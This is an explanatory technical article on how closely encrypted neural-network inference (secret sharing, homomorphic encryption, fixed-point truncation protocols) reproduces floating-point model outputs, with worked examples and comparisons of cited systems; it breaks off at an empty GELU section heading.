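# Numerical fidelity of secure neural network inference: comparing encrypted outputs with floating-point baselines

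## What secure inference computes and what it is compared with

Secure inference runs a neural network on inputs, and often with weights, that stay hidden from the computers doing the arithmetic. For example, a hospital may hold a chest X-ray that privacy law forbids it to share, while a diagnostics company holds a trained network that it does not want to give away. Secure inference gives the hospital the network's reading of the image without showing the image to the company or the weights to the hospital. *Efficient ML Models for Practical Secure Inference* (Ganesan, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) centres on this case. Similarly, a drug company that wants to know how strongly its unpublished drug candidates bind to a protein may have to use another organisation's model on machines it does not own. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob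 and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two servers compute the prediction without either learning the molecule.

Anyone who receives an answer from secure inference needs to know whether the ordinary model would have given the same one. Developers train and test networks in floating point, which stores a number as significant digits and an exponent. Most secure protocols compute on integers or noisy ciphertexts instead, and many replace a network's more computationally demanding functions with simpler ones. The output therefore differs a little from the plaintext baseline's, which is the output of the same model run without encryption.

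Secure inference systems vary widely in how closely they reproduce the original model's computation. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for secure inference on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It classes 40 of them as approximating the model, 14 as modifying it and 7 as exact. The largest model in its main comparison has 13 billion parameters, a maximum that has not changed since 2024, so nearly all the evidence on numerical fidelity comes from networks that are small by present standards.

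### Secret sharing and homomorphic encryption

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking shares that reveal it only when combined. The shares are elements of a ring, here the integers modulo a power of two, where counting past the largest number leads back to zero. Pentyala and colleagues illustrate this with the modulus 256. To share the number 5, its owner gives server A a random number, say 201, and gives server B 5 − 201, which is 60 modulo 256. The shares add up to 261, which is 5 modulo 256. Server A learns nothing about the secret from 201, because it could have held the same share if the secret were −5, which the ring represents as 251. Server B would then have held 50.

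The servers can compute on shares without combining them. For 3x + 2, each server triples its own share, and A alone adds the 2. A gets 605, which is 93 modulo 256, and B gets 180. These add up to 273, which is 17 modulo 256, the correct answer for x = 5.

To multiply two shared numbers x and y, the servers need some communication and a prepared "triple" of two random numbers a and b and their product c = ab, which they also hold as shares. They reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which exposes nothing about x or y because a and b are random, and then compute shares of c + d·b + e·a + d·e, which equals xy exactly. With x = 5, y = 7, a = 100 and b = 30, the four terms are 184, 222, 4 and 137 modulo 256, and their sum is 547, which is 35 modulo 256.

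None of these steps involves rounding. Addition and multiplication on shares are exact in the ring, and numerical error enters only because a neural network works with real numbers, which must first be converted to integers.

Real systems mostly use the modulus 2^64, since 64-bit processors already wrap around at that point. Some use three servers instead of two. In *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a system for transformers that reappears throughout the literature, three random numbers add up to the secret and each server holds two of them. The exactness also depends on the servers following the protocol. Das and colleagues count 55 of their 62 systems as protecting only against "semi-honest" participants, who may try to learn secrets but do follow it. In the plain scheme above, a server that secretly added 1 to its share would turn the 5 into a 6, and the other server could not tell.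 Almost all published work on numerical fidelity assumes that no server does this.

Homomorphic encryption can do the same with a single server. The client encrypts its input, the server computes on the ciphertext, and only the client can decrypt the result. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) distinguishes partially homomorphic schemes, which allow either additions or multiplications, from somewhat homomorphic schemes, which allow a limited number of both, and fully homomorphic schemes, which allow any computation. The ciphertexts contain random noise that grows as the server computes. Some schemes remove it completely at decryption if it has stayed below a limit, but CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers, leaves a little of it in the result. In the review by Das and colleagues, 24 systems use computation among several parties, 17 use homomorphic encryption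 and 19 use a hybrid. The hybrids typically use encryption for the matrix products and shares for the rest.

### Why integers, and what fixed-point numbers lose

Shares have to be integers because the scheme depends on exact wrap-around. A 64-bit floating-point number has only 53 bits of precision, so it rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53, and almost every random 64-bit share is larger than that. The product of two 64-bit shares can be 128 bits long, and floating point keeps only the highest 53 of those bits. Arithmetic in the ring needs the lowest 64, so none of the needed bits remain when the product is full length.

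Graphics cards, which do floating-point matrix products very fast, can still do this integer arithmetic. The program cuts each 64-bit integer into four 16-bit pieces, multiplies the pieces in floating point, and reassembles the result. Products this small are exact in floating point, so the hardware adds no rounding error. Pentyala and colleagues use this method, as do Knott, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) in *CRYPTEN*, a secure-computation framework from Facebook's AI research group.

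Protocols can also emulate floating-point numbers on shares. Frederiksen, Lindstrøm and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Efficient and Secure Fixed-point Computation*, observe that fixed-point computation has been more widely adopted in practice because it is simpler and more efficient.

Fixed-point encoding multiplies a real number by 2^f and rounds the result to an integer, where f is the number of fractional bits. Dividing by 2^f decodes it. Negative numbers take the upper half of the ring, so in a 64-bit ring −1 becomes 2^64 − 2^f. Dong and colleagues use a 64-bit ring with f = 18, which makes the scaling factor 262,144.

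For example, a weight of 0.1 multiplied by 2^18 is 26,214.4, which rounds to 26,214 and decodes to 0.0999985, an error of about 1.5 millionths. Rounding can change a value by at most half a unit, which is 2^−19, or about 1.9 millionths. An activation (a number passing through the network) of 2.7 becomes 707,788.8 and rounds to 707,789.

Multiplying the two integers gives 18,553,980,846. Each factor has the scale 2^18, so the product has the scale 2^36, and dividing it by 2^18 only once would give about 70,778 instead of 0.27. To return to the original scale, the protocol drops the lowest 18 bits, a step called truncation. This leaves 70,777, which decodes to 0.269993. The true product, 0.27, is 70,778.88 in units of 2^-18, so the result is 1.88 units too low. Rounding the two inputs accounts for 1.06 units of the error, and dropping the bits accounts for the other 0.82.

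The doubled scale also leaves fewer bits for the integer part. Of the 64 bits, one holds the sign and 18 hold the fraction, so 45 remain for the integer part and values can reach about 35 trillion in either direction. Right after a multiplication, the fraction takes 36 bits and 27 remain, enough for values up to about 134 million. A second multiplication without truncation would leave 9 bits, enough for values up to 512, and a third would need 72 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring. Protocols therefore truncate after almost every multiplication. In a matrix product, they can first add up the products at the doubled scale and truncate each sum once, provided the integer part of the running total fits in 27 bits.

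Single precision, the common 32-bit floating-point format, keeps 24 significant bits at any magnitude, so its rounding error grows roughly in proportion to the number. Fixed-point rounding error has the same bound for all numbers. With 18 fractional bits, fixed-point numbers have the same spacing as single precision between 32 and 64, finer spacing above 64 and coarser spacing below 32. The fixed-point error for an entry of 0.0001 can reach almost 2 per cent, and any entry smaller than 2^−19 in magnitude becomes zero. A fixed-point format would need nearly 280 bits to cover everything single precision can represent.

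Designers therefore have to choose bit widths, and their choices differ. Pentyala and colleagues keep 16 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020), a two-party framework from Microsoft Research, tunes the total width for each network on validation data. Thirty-two bits were enough for the image classifiers DenseNet121 and SqueezeNet to match their reported accuracy, but a third classifier, ResNet50, needed 37.

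### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, usually of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of similar blocks. The two main parts of each block are attention and a feed-forward network. In the attention part, matrix products turn the vectors into three matrices, Q, K and V. The product of Q with the transpose of K gives a score for how relevant each token is to each other token. The softmax function turns every row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and these weights determine how much of each row of V goes into the output. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, applying a matrix product, a smooth non-linear function (GELU in many models) and another matrix product.

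Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread so that the numbers stay in a manageable range. Each part then adds its output to its input vector. This running vector, the residual stream, connects the first block with the last.

| Part | Formula | What happens to it in a fixed-point protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | sums of products | exact in the ring, then one truncation for each output number |
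| Softmax | exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ) | approximated exponential and reciprocal, with truncations inside |
| GELU | x·Φ(x), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution | usually polynomials on separate intervals |
| Layer normalisation | γ·(xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β | approximated inverse square root, then products |
| Residual addition | x + output of the part | exact, but it keeps every earlier error |

The last row has no counterpart in ordinary arithmetic. Floating-point addition rounds, and its result can depend on the order of the terms, whereas adding fixed-point numbers of equal scale is exact unless the sum overflows.

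Designers concentrate on the middle rows to reduce computation and communication. In ordinary inference, matrix products take most of the time. Das and colleagues describe how cryptography reverses this. Matrix products with the weights become comparatively fast, while softmax, GELU and layer normalisation dominate the running time because they need many rounds of messages between the parties or long chains of multiplications on ciphertexts. Which function is hardest depends on the method. GELU requires the most communication between parties, but under homomorphic encryption it is a fairly simple polynomial, and the inverse square root in layer normalisation is harder. Most published speed-ups for transformers therefore change these functions in some way, and each change moves the output away from the original model's.

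### Three references for one secure run

The meaning of a reported "match" depends on whether the secure run was compared with the exact real-valued function, the floating-point program or a plaintext simulation of the fixed-point program.

The exact function is the mathematical function evaluated with unlimited precision. Nobody can run a whole network this way, but for a single function, high-precision arithmetic comes as close as a test requires. Designers use this reference to judge approximations. Dong and colleagues, for example, report a maximum error of about 0.014 for their GELU polynomials. Their starting formula uses a hyperbolic tangent and is itself an approximation of x·Φ(x). Some networks are trained with the hyperbolic tangent version of GELU and others with x·Φ(x), so designers must choose which one to use as the reference.

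The floating-point program is the trained network as its developers run it. It is the reference that matters to the hospital and the drug company, because all clinical or laboratory testing of the model will have used it. The program has its own rounding errors, and the last digits of its output can change with the hardware.

A plaintext simulation performs the same integer operations as the secure protocol, with the same scale, rounding and polynomials, but on one machine and without cryptography. MP-SPDZ's *Getting Started*, the manual of a toolkit for comparing secure protocols, documents a single command that runs the compiled program in the clear, which it calls emulation. Simulations are popular because secure protocols send so much data. Ganesan and colleagues put the traffic for one X-ray on DenseNet-121 at almost 3 terabytes, too much to measure accuracy on a test set by running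 the protocol itself, so they ran the fixed-point program in the clear.

This substitution is sound only if the protocol reproduces the simulation exactly, which CrypTFlow2 proves for its own protocols. Rathee and colleagues derive a formula for dividing a shared number by a public one, with correction terms for the errors that dividing each share separately would cause, and build protocols that compute the corrections. The secure output therefore matches that of the fixed-point program bit for bit on every input. Many earlier protocols truncated each share locally, which takes less work but can make the lowest bit wrong and, rarely, the whole number. Rathee and colleagues object that such errors can accumulate until the secure and clear runs diverge.

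Papers in this field often use "cleartext" to mean the fixed-point program run without encryption, which readers can mistake for the original floating-point program. Ganesan and colleagues require secure inference to match clear-text inference exactly, to rule out any loss of accuracy. CrypTFlow2 meets this requirement, but the match is with the fixed-point program. The difference between the secure and floating-point outputs is at most the difference between the secure and fixed-point outputs plus the difference between the fixed-point and floating-point outputs. CrypTFlow2's proof shows that the first of these is zero. For the second, Rathee and colleagues rely on measurements, which showed that with enough bits the fixed-point networks reached the accuracy reported for the originals.

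Sometimes it is unclear which ordinary model should be the baseline. Pentyala and colleagues entered a competition whose reference was a published network called DeepDTAGen, but they replaced it with a smaller network of their own that suits secure computation better. Their secure run agrees closely with the floating-point version of the smaller network. This does not imply agreement with DeepDTAGen, whose individual predictions the smaller network was not meant to reproduce. The competition required only accuracy within 2 per cent of the reference.

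### Four sources of difference

Encoding error arises when a real number becomes a fixed-point integer, as 0.1 did above, and affects each weight and input once. Truncation error arises repeatedly, after multiplications throughout the network, and its size depends on the protocol. Function approximation replaces softmax, GELU or the inverse square root with functions that take less computation, and its error can be far larger than a rounding error. For example, a deviation of 0.014 is more than 3,600 units at 18 fractional bits. Encryption noise appears only where the scheme leaves noise in the decrypted result, as CKKS does, so a system that works purely on shares has only the other three errors.

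Comparisons with different baselines can separate the sources of error. Any difference between the secure run and a deterministic simulation must come from encryption noise or from randomness in the truncation protocol. The difference between the simulation and the floating-point program combines the effects of encoding, ordinary truncation and function approximation. Running the floating-point program with the approximated functions substituted shows how much of that difference the approximation causes.

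Pentyala and colleagues removed one source of error by designing a network that uses only matrix products with public weights, maxima, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their protocol computes comparisons exactly, so the only remaining error comes from fixed-point arithmetic. On a standard set of drug-protein pairs, the secure predictions differ from the floating-point ones by 0.015 per cent on average. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the success rates on binding and non-binding pairs, is 0.848 for both. Retraining the same network from different random starting points changes balanced accuracy far more, with an average of about 0.82 over such runs.

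### Proved bounds and observed matches

The agreement in the drug experiment is an observed match, meaning that a summary number came out equal or nearly equal when both versions ran on a particular set of inputs. A proved bound guarantees that for every input in a stated range, the secure output differs from the reference by at most some ε, possibly except with a small stated probability. The theorem behind CrypTFlow2 gives such a bound, with ε equal to zero and the fixed-point program as the reference.

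An average error of 0.015 per cent does not limit the error on the next molecule, and it would hardly change if one prediction in several thousand were off by a few per cent. A bound does limit the error on the next molecule, but it may be too loose to be useful. Suppose a classifier gives its two leading classes scores of 4.1 and 3.9. If the bound on the error in each score is 0.05, the top class cannot change, because the gap of 0.2 is more than twice the bound. If the bound is 0.5, it cannot rule out a change in the top class, even when the actual error is tiny.

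Papers in this field do not always distinguish measured agreement from a guaranteed limit on error. Dong and colleagues say they compare PUMA with floating-point runs "to show our precision guarantee". They report benchmark scores for six language models, and the secure and ordinary versions differ by at most 0.011 on the classification tasks. These scores are good evidence that PUMA's approximations do little harm on similar text. However, they do not limit the error for a sentence outside the benchmarks, as a hospital or drug company would expect a "guarantee" to do.

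## Truncation after multiplication

An ordinary processor truncates a fixed-point product by dropping its lowest bits with a single shift instruction. Servers that hold only shares of the product cannot do this directly, because the low bits of a share are random. They can either shift their own shares, which introduces some errors, or exchange messages to remove the errors. The method determines whether a secure run matches the fixed-point program exactly, differs from it by small rounding errors, or has rare but enormous errors.

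### Shifting each share locally

The truncation method with the least overhead comes from SecureML, a system for private machine learning that Payman Mohassel and Yupeng Zhang published in 2017. It needs no messages between the servers, and the drug-screening system of Pentyala and colleagues uses it. Suppose two servers hold shares of a number x in a ring of L bits and want to drop f bits. Server A's share is x + R and server B's is −R, where R is a random mask. Server A drops the lowest f bits of its share. Server B negates its share to get R, drops the lowest f bits and negates the result. The new shares add up to roughly (x + R)/2^f − R/2^f, which is x/2^f.

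The approximation can go wrong in two ways. The examples below illustrate both using integers modulo 256, with x = 75 and f = 4, so the servers divide by 16. The exact quotient is 4.69, and ordinary truncation gives 4. The last row comes from *SoK: Truncation Untangled* (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025), a systematic comparison of truncation protocols.

| Mask R | A's share, x + R | A's share, shifted | R, shifted | Result |
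|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 175 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 70 | 145 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 224 | 43 | 2 | 14 | −12 |

The 5 in the middle row is a last-bit error. Dividing 75 by 16 gives 4 with remainder 11, and dividing the mask 70 by 16 leaves remainder 6. The remainders add up to 17, which is more than 16, so 1 carries into the part that server A keeps. With the mask 100, the remainders are 11 and 4, and nothing carries.

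A carry happens for 11 of the 16 possible remainders of the mask. The servers therefore get 5 with probability 11/16 and 4 with probability 5/16, which averages to 4.6875. Local truncation is thus a form of unbiased random rounding, whereas ordinary truncation always rounds down and is half a unit too low on average. In the earlier example of 0.1 times 2.7, the quotient before rounding was 70,777.82. Ordinary truncation always gives 70,777, while local truncation gives 70,778 in 82 per cent of runs and 70,777 in the rest.

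Zbudila, Pohle and colleagues, in *MaSTer* (2024), derive the exact form of both errors. The result equals the truncated value plus c₁ plus c₂·2^(L−f), where c₁ and c₂ are each −1, 0 or 1. The first term, c₁, is the last-bit error, and the second, c₂·2^(L−f), is the wrap error. The last-bit error can only be 0 or 1 for positive numbers and 0 or −1 for negative ones. Because it depends on the mask, two secure runs on the same input can differ in their last bits.

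### Wrap errors and slack

In the last row of the table, server A's share should have been 75 + 224 = 299. Values in the ring wrap around after 255, so A holds 43, which is 256 too low. This error does not matter before the shift, because arithmetic in the ring is modulo 256. Dividing by 16 reduces the error to 16, which is not a multiple of 256, so the answer is −12 instead of 4.

In a 64-bit ring with 18 fractional bits, a wrap error is 2^46 units, or about 268 million after decoding. It turns a positive number into a large negative one, and vice versa.

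For x = 75, the sum x + R exceeds 255 when R is 181 or more, which covers 75 of the 256 masks, or 29 per cent. In general, x and −x each fail for exactly |x| of the 2^L masks, so the probability of a wrap error is |x|/2^L. SecureML's theorem uses a simpler bound that needs only the largest possible size of x. If |x| is below 2^a, every mask from 2^a up to 2^L − 2^a is safe for both signs. At most 2^(a+1) masks can therefore fail, and the probability of a wrap error is at most 2^(a+1−L).

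Designers control this probability with slack, the high bits they leave unused. Each extra bit of slack halves the bound. Fractional bits use up slack quickly because a product has twice as many of them as each factor. One more fractional bit halves the rounding error but makes a wrap error four times as likely.

The same formula shows why the method fails in a 32-bit ring. With 10 fractional bits, a product of size 1 becomes 2^20, and its probability of a wrap error is 2^20/2^32, or 1 in 4,096. A network that truncates a million such products would have about 240 wrap errors per input.

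### A worked example for a transformer

PUMA's 64-bit format with 18 fractional bits is a realistic setting for a transformer. Suppose every product is below 32 in absolute value. Before truncation, products have a scale of 2^36, so the integers representing them stay below 2^5 · 2^36 = 2^41 in absolute value, and a = 41. The bound is then 2^(41+1−64) = 2^−22 per truncation, or about 1 in 4.2 million.

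Researchers reported at the 2025 NDSS security conference that one GPT-2 inference requires roughly 3.9 million GELU evaluations. If each evaluation needs one truncation, the bound permits 3.9 million/4.2 million, or about 0.93, wrap errors per inference on average. Real GELU polynomials need several truncations each, and matrix products and softmax add more. The bound therefore gives almost no assurance, because it allows about one error of 268 million in every inference.

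The actual number of wrap errors is probably much lower. The bound treats every product as if its size were 32, but the exact probability is proportional to the product's size. For a product of 0.5 it is 2^35/2^64, or 1 in 537 million. If the 3.9 million products averaged 0.5 in size, there would be about 0.007 wrap errors per inference, or one in roughly 138 inferences. The expected number of wrap errors is the sum of the products' fixed-point sizes divided by 2^64, whether or not the errors are independent. One product of 32 adds as much to this sum as 64 products of 0.5, so a few unusually large activations can account for most of the expected errors.

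If one inference in 138 is damaged, most tests will miss the problem. A run of a 300-question benchmark would include about two damaged inferences, which might not visibly change the score. A service that answered a million requests a day would produce about 7,000 damaged inferences daily.

The bound also does not measure how much damage a wrap error does. If the error makes a positive activation hugely negative, ReLU sets it to zero, which the network may tolerate. In a transformer, the wrong number enters the residual stream, and the next layer normalisation squares it. The square of 268 million does not fit in the ring at double scale, so everything computed from that token afterwards is probably meaningless.

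Pentyala and colleagues argue that the failure probability is small because their values stay far below 2^63. This is true of a single truncation, but their network's convolutions and dense layers produce about 9,000 outputs per prediction. If each output needs one truncation with 16 fractional bits and products stay below 32, the bound allows at most one wrap error in about 7,400 predictions. The competition they entered allowed for up to hundreds of thousands of inputs, and at that rate 100,000 molecules could include about 13 wildly wrong predictions. The number would be lower if the values were smaller.

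### Three servers and shared random pairs

Local truncation works for two servers because two random shares of a small number almost always add up to that number plus 2^L, the size of the ring, and server B's double negation corrects for the extra 2^L. Three random shares add up to the number plus 2^L in about half of all cases and plus 2·2^L in the other half. No server can tell from its own share which case has occurred, so any fixed correction would be wrong by 2^(L−f) about half the time.

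ABY3, a three-server framework from 2018, offers two solutions, both of which Zbudila and colleagues describe. Each server holds two of the three shares, so if all servers follow the protocol, two of them can regroup the three shares into two. These two servers then shift their shares locally and share the result with the third. This takes one round and 64 bits of communication per server in a 64-bit ring. The failure probability is about the same as with two servers.

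ABY3's other solution uses a random number r that nobody knows. The servers hold shares of r and of r′, which is r with its lowest f bits dropped. They reveal x − r, which leaks nothing about x because r is random, shift it right by f bits, and add the result to their shares of r′. With x = 75, f = 4 and r = 100, the servers reveal −25, which shifts to −2 (rounding down). Since r′ is 6, the sum is 4, the correct result. With r = 30, they reveal 45, and the sum is 2 + 1 = 3, a last-bit error. Wrap errors are also still possible, since x − r can fall outside the signed range.

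The servers prepare the pairs before the input arrives, usually by generating random shared bits and building both r and r′ from them. Producing consistent pairs takes much more communication than using them.

If the servers hold shares of each bit of r, they can also correct the wrap error. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues credit this method to Dalskov and colleagues, who introduced it for quantised neural networks. It requires the top bit of x to be zero. The servers reveal c = x + r, whose top bit differs from that of r exactly when the lower bits carry into it. Since the servers hold a share of r's top bit, they can compute a share of this carry without learning it and add it back at the correct bit position.

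The mask r = 224 gave a wrong result in the earlier table but now gives the correct one. The servers reveal c = 43. The top bit of c is 0 and the top bit of r is 1, so a carry has occurred. Without the top bit and the lowest four bits, c becomes 2 and r becomes 6. The carry adds 128/16 = 8, so the result is 2 − 6 + 8 = 4.

To handle negative numbers, the servers add 2^(L−1) before the truncation and subtract its shifted value afterwards, which requires one spare bit. If the number fits, only last-bit errors remain and wrap errors never occur; otherwise the truncation always fails. The version by Dalskov and colleagues sends ten ring elements per truncation in three rounds. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues reduce this to five elements, three of them sent in advance, and one round.

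### Exact truncation

Exact truncation always gives the same result as an ordinary shift. The direct method converts the shares of the number into shares of its individual bits, relabels the bits to move each one down f places, and converts back. Both conversions require the servers to run an addition circuit on shared bits, and the number of rounds grows at least with the logarithm of L.

A more efficient variant starts from the locally shifted shares and corrects for the carry out of the low bits and for the wrap. It requires one bit of slack but does not compute every bit of the sum. The wrap correction takes most of the communication because it involves all L bits, whereas the carry correction involves only the low f bits. Detecting a wrap is a comparison problem, and *Improved Secure Two-party Computation from a Geometric Perspective* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats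 a wrap-detection protocol as a basic building block of truncation.

The table shows what one truncation by 18 bits requires in a 64-bit ring. The figures come from formulas that Zbudila and colleagues list, with a 128-bit security parameter.

| Protocol | Servers | Bits sent per server | Rounds | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureML | 2 | 0 | 0 | last-bit and wrap |
| ABY3, all servers honest | 3 | 64 | 1 | last-bit and wrap |
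| Cheetah | 2 | 832 | 6 | last-bit |
| CrypTFlow2 | 2 | 10,688 | 7 | none |

Cheetah, a two-server system from 2022, sends far less data than CrypTFlow2, mainly because its communication does not depend on the security parameter, which CrypTFlow2 multiplies by the 64 bits of the ring. Cheetah also removes only the wrap error, skipping the last-bit correction that accounts for about 2,300 of CrypTFlow2's 10,688 bits. Zou et al. call a truncation "faithful" only if it gives the correct quotient with certainty, which requires removing both errors, whereas Zbudila and colleagues also apply the word to protocols with last-bit errors. A reader who wants bit-for-bit agreement with the fixed-point program should therefore check which meaning an author uses.

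### Accuracy on image classifiers

Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues implemented these methods in one framework and measured their effect on the accuracy of image classifiers. They varied the ring size (16, 32 or 64 bits) and tried every practical number of fractional bits. Their networks ranged from LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, to VGG-16, a large network from 2014, on ImageNet. The baseline was floating-point inference in PyTorch. The table gives the numbers of fractional bits for which the secure network lost at most one percentage point of accuracy.

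| Network and data | Ring | Local | One bit of slack, last-bit errors | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 32 bits | none | none | 6–11 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 64 bits | 6–18 | 6–21 | 6–27 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 32 bits | none | 5 | none |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 64 bits | 5–16 | 5–21 | 5–21 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 32 bits | none | 7–12 | 7–12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 64 bits | 7–18 | 7–28 | 7–28 |

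Local truncation never works for these networks in a 32-bit ring. In the 64-bit ring, it stops working at a lower precision than the other methods do, as the formula for wrap errors predicts. VGG-16 produces about 13.5 million activations per ImageNet image. If they averaged 5 in magnitude, there would be on average about one wrap error in every four images at 18 fractional bits and about one per image at 19.

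The upper limit on fractional bits for exact truncation has a different cause, overflow. On ImageNet, VGG-16 tolerates 12 fractional bits in the 32-bit ring and 28 in the 64-bit ring, and in both cases 7 bits remain for the integer part of a product. On CIFAR-10, the limits for VGG-16 leave 21 bits, so the values in that network must be thousands of times larger, although the architecture is nearly the same. The CIFAR-10 network was trained from scratch without weight decay, which keeps weights small. Training can therefore affect which truncation method is safe. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, local truncation in a 32-bit ring came close to baseline accuracy at 6 fractional bits when the network was trained with weight decay, but no setting did without weight decay.

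The larger ring adds more time than the extra messages of a better truncation method. With three servers on a 1 Gbit/s network with 2 ms of delay, VGG-16 on ImageNet takes 19.3 seconds with local truncation in a 64-bit ring. In a 32-bit ring, it takes 8.8 seconds with the one-bit-slack method and 9.3 seconds with the faster exact method. Exact truncation adds more time where it makes up more of the work. ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 in the 32-bit ring takes 5.7 seconds with the one-bit-slack method, 11.9 seconds with the faster exact method and 22 seconds with full conversion to bits.

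Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues recommend the one-bit-slack method, the more efficient exact method, or a mixture that uses local truncation only for average pooling, where the numbers are small. As a baseline they suggest a 32-bit ring with 10 fractional bits, which they say closely matches ordinary accuracy for most models. With these settings, however, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 loses more than five points of accuracy under every method, and so does ResNet50 under the one-bit-slack method. The baseline suits the ImageNet networks, but a developer would have to check the range of values in any other network before using it.

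They also report that 32-bit secure inference exactly matches PyTorch's accuracy on ImageNet. The test used 128 images, and both versions classified the same number correctly (106 for VGG-16). A sample of that size could easily miss a true difference of one or two percentage points, and the two versions could still have given different answers on individual images.

One earlier study recommended 26 fractional bits for local truncation in a 64-bit ring, because its test code did not draw random values and so the wrap errors did not appear. At that setting, a product of size 1 fails once in 4,096 truncations. Later work suggested 15 bits, and most systems use between 12 and 16.

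### Do the results extend to larger models?

Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues argue that 64-bit fixed-point arithmetic will suffice for larger models, and support this with an experiment on the last layer of VGG-16. With 13 fractional bits and the one-bit-slack method, no class score differed from the floating-point score by more than 0.012. The smallest gap between any two of the top five classes was 0.22, about nine times the safe threshold of twice the error given earlier.

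This is better evidence than an accuracy figure because it shows how far the answers were from changing. However, it comes from a few batches of images and one network with 16 weight layers. The smallest gap would shrink with more images, since some are nearly ambiguous to the network. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and the top two are often almost tied.

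For transformers, they run no experiments of their own and base their argument on BOLT, a two-server system that reaches accuracy comparable to PyTorch's on the language model BERT with 37 bits, 12 of them fractional. BOLT's approximation of GELU has an error of up to about 0.001, which is four units at that precision, and its approximation of the hyperbolic tangent is off by up to 27 units. They conclude that the approximated functions, rather than the fixed-point format, cause most of the error in transformers. This is plausible for last-bit errors but does not apply to wrap errors, which are far larger than any approximation error. Under local truncation, a 64-bit ring makes wrap errors rare but does not eliminate them.

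### Truncating less often

Frederiksen and colleagues note that fixed-point protocols still need a secure truncation after each multiplication, and they propose a different construction. A simpler remedy is to delay the truncation until it can be combined with another operation. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues do this in image classifiers by leaving a layer's output at double scale until the next ReLU. The servers can compute the sign that ReLU needs from the untruncated value, and the circuit for the sign already performs much of the computation needed for exact truncation. For VGG-16 on ImageNet in a 32-bit ring, the delay reduces the traffic of full bit conversion from 1,305 to 1,039 megabytes, but it increases the traffic of local truncation from 773 to 828 megabytes.

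The delay also improves accuracy. ReLU uses the sign of the untruncated number to set negative values to zero, so a wrap error in a negative value does not affect the output. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 with 5 fractional bits in a 32-bit ring reached 51 per cent with the one-bit-slack method. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues raised this to 81 per cent by adding the delay and a more efficient encoding for average pooling. The ordinary accuracy was 82 per cent.

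Transformers offer more opportunities to skip truncations because they contain long chains of multiplications. Before the run, software can track the largest possible value through the network and insert a truncation only where the next operation could overflow, given the ring size and the number of fractional bits. With 12 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring, a product of four factors still has 15 bits for its integer part, enough for values up to 32,768. One truncation then replaces three, and the intermediate results are not rounded.

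Delayed truncation does not work well with local truncation. With 18 fractional bits, a product of three factors has a scale of 2^54, so a value of 32 is stored as 2^59. Shifting its shares locally would cause a wrap error once in 32 attempts, so delaying truncation is safe only with a protocol that detects the wrap.

Another proposal is to reduce wrap errors by truncating both factors before multiplying, but Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues show that this is equivalent to using half as many fractional bits from the start.

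Low-bit quantised models, which store weights and activations as small integers (for example, of 4 bits), can replace some truncations with table lookups. A function of a 4-bit number has only 16 possible inputs, so a trusted dealer can list all the outputs in a table, already rounded to the right scale. The dealer rotates the table by a secret offset and gives each server a random-looking share of every entry. The servers reveal the input plus the offset and read their shares of the entry at that position. The result has no truncation or approximation error.

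The method does not extend to wide numbers, because the table doubles in size with every additional input bit. Matrix products also still need a truncation, because the sum of 768 products of 4-bit numbers takes about 18 bits and the servers must reduce it to a few bits before a table lookup. Quantisation changes the model far more than an 18-bit fixed-point format does, but it involves no cryptography, so developers can measure its effect on unencrypted data with as many examples as they like.

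### Security of the rounding step

The random rounding in these protocols also raises a security question. In a protocol that reveals x + r, both the number that the servers see and the rounding of the result depend on r. If x = 75 and the divisor is again 16, the remainder is 11, and the result is rounded up exactly when the remainder of the revealed number is smaller than 11. A server that sees the revealed number and later learns how the result was rounded therefore learns whether the discarded remainder of x was larger than the remainder of the revealed number.

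Security proofs usually compare a protocol with an imaginary trusted party that rounds at random, independently of anything the servers have seen. Li and colleagues argued at the USENIX Security conference in 2023 that truncation with random rounding fails this standard, because the rounding depends on the same randomness that hides the input. The same objection applies to SecureML's local truncation, in which the mask R both hides x and determines the rounding.

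Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues describe two responses. Orca, a system for graphics cards, uses a truncation whose rounding does not reuse the randomness that hides the input. Santos and colleagues instead redefined the standard of comparison and proved that the existing protocols are secure under it. Their proof does not change the arithmetic, so accuracy results for those protocols remain valid.

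A server that does not follow the protocol can shift its share wrongly and change the result to almost anything. ABY3 protects against this with random pairs that the servers verify in advance. This protection takes about 2,300 bits per server for each truncation in the 64-bit example, according to the formula that Zbudila and colleagues give. Their own protocol, MaSTer, needs 64 bits and no preparation. It regroups three shares into two, as ABY3 does, and also checks that the servers' shifted shares are consistent.

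MaSTer retains both last-bit and wrap errors. It also gives a cheating server slightly more influence over the result than an ideal truncation would. Zbudila and colleagues argue that a model with enough fractional bits tolerates this influence. They tested the protocol on a network that sorts heartbeats from electrocardiograms into five classes. The network reached 95.9 per cent accuracy, and total throughput was about twice that of ABY3's protected truncation.

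## Approximating GELU, softmax and layer normalisation

The ring has no direct operation for the exponentials, divisions and square roots in GELU, softmax and layer normalisation. Protocols therefore compute approximations built from multiplications, comparisons or lookup tables. The choice of approximation often determines how much the secure outputs differ from those of the floating-point model.

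### GELU

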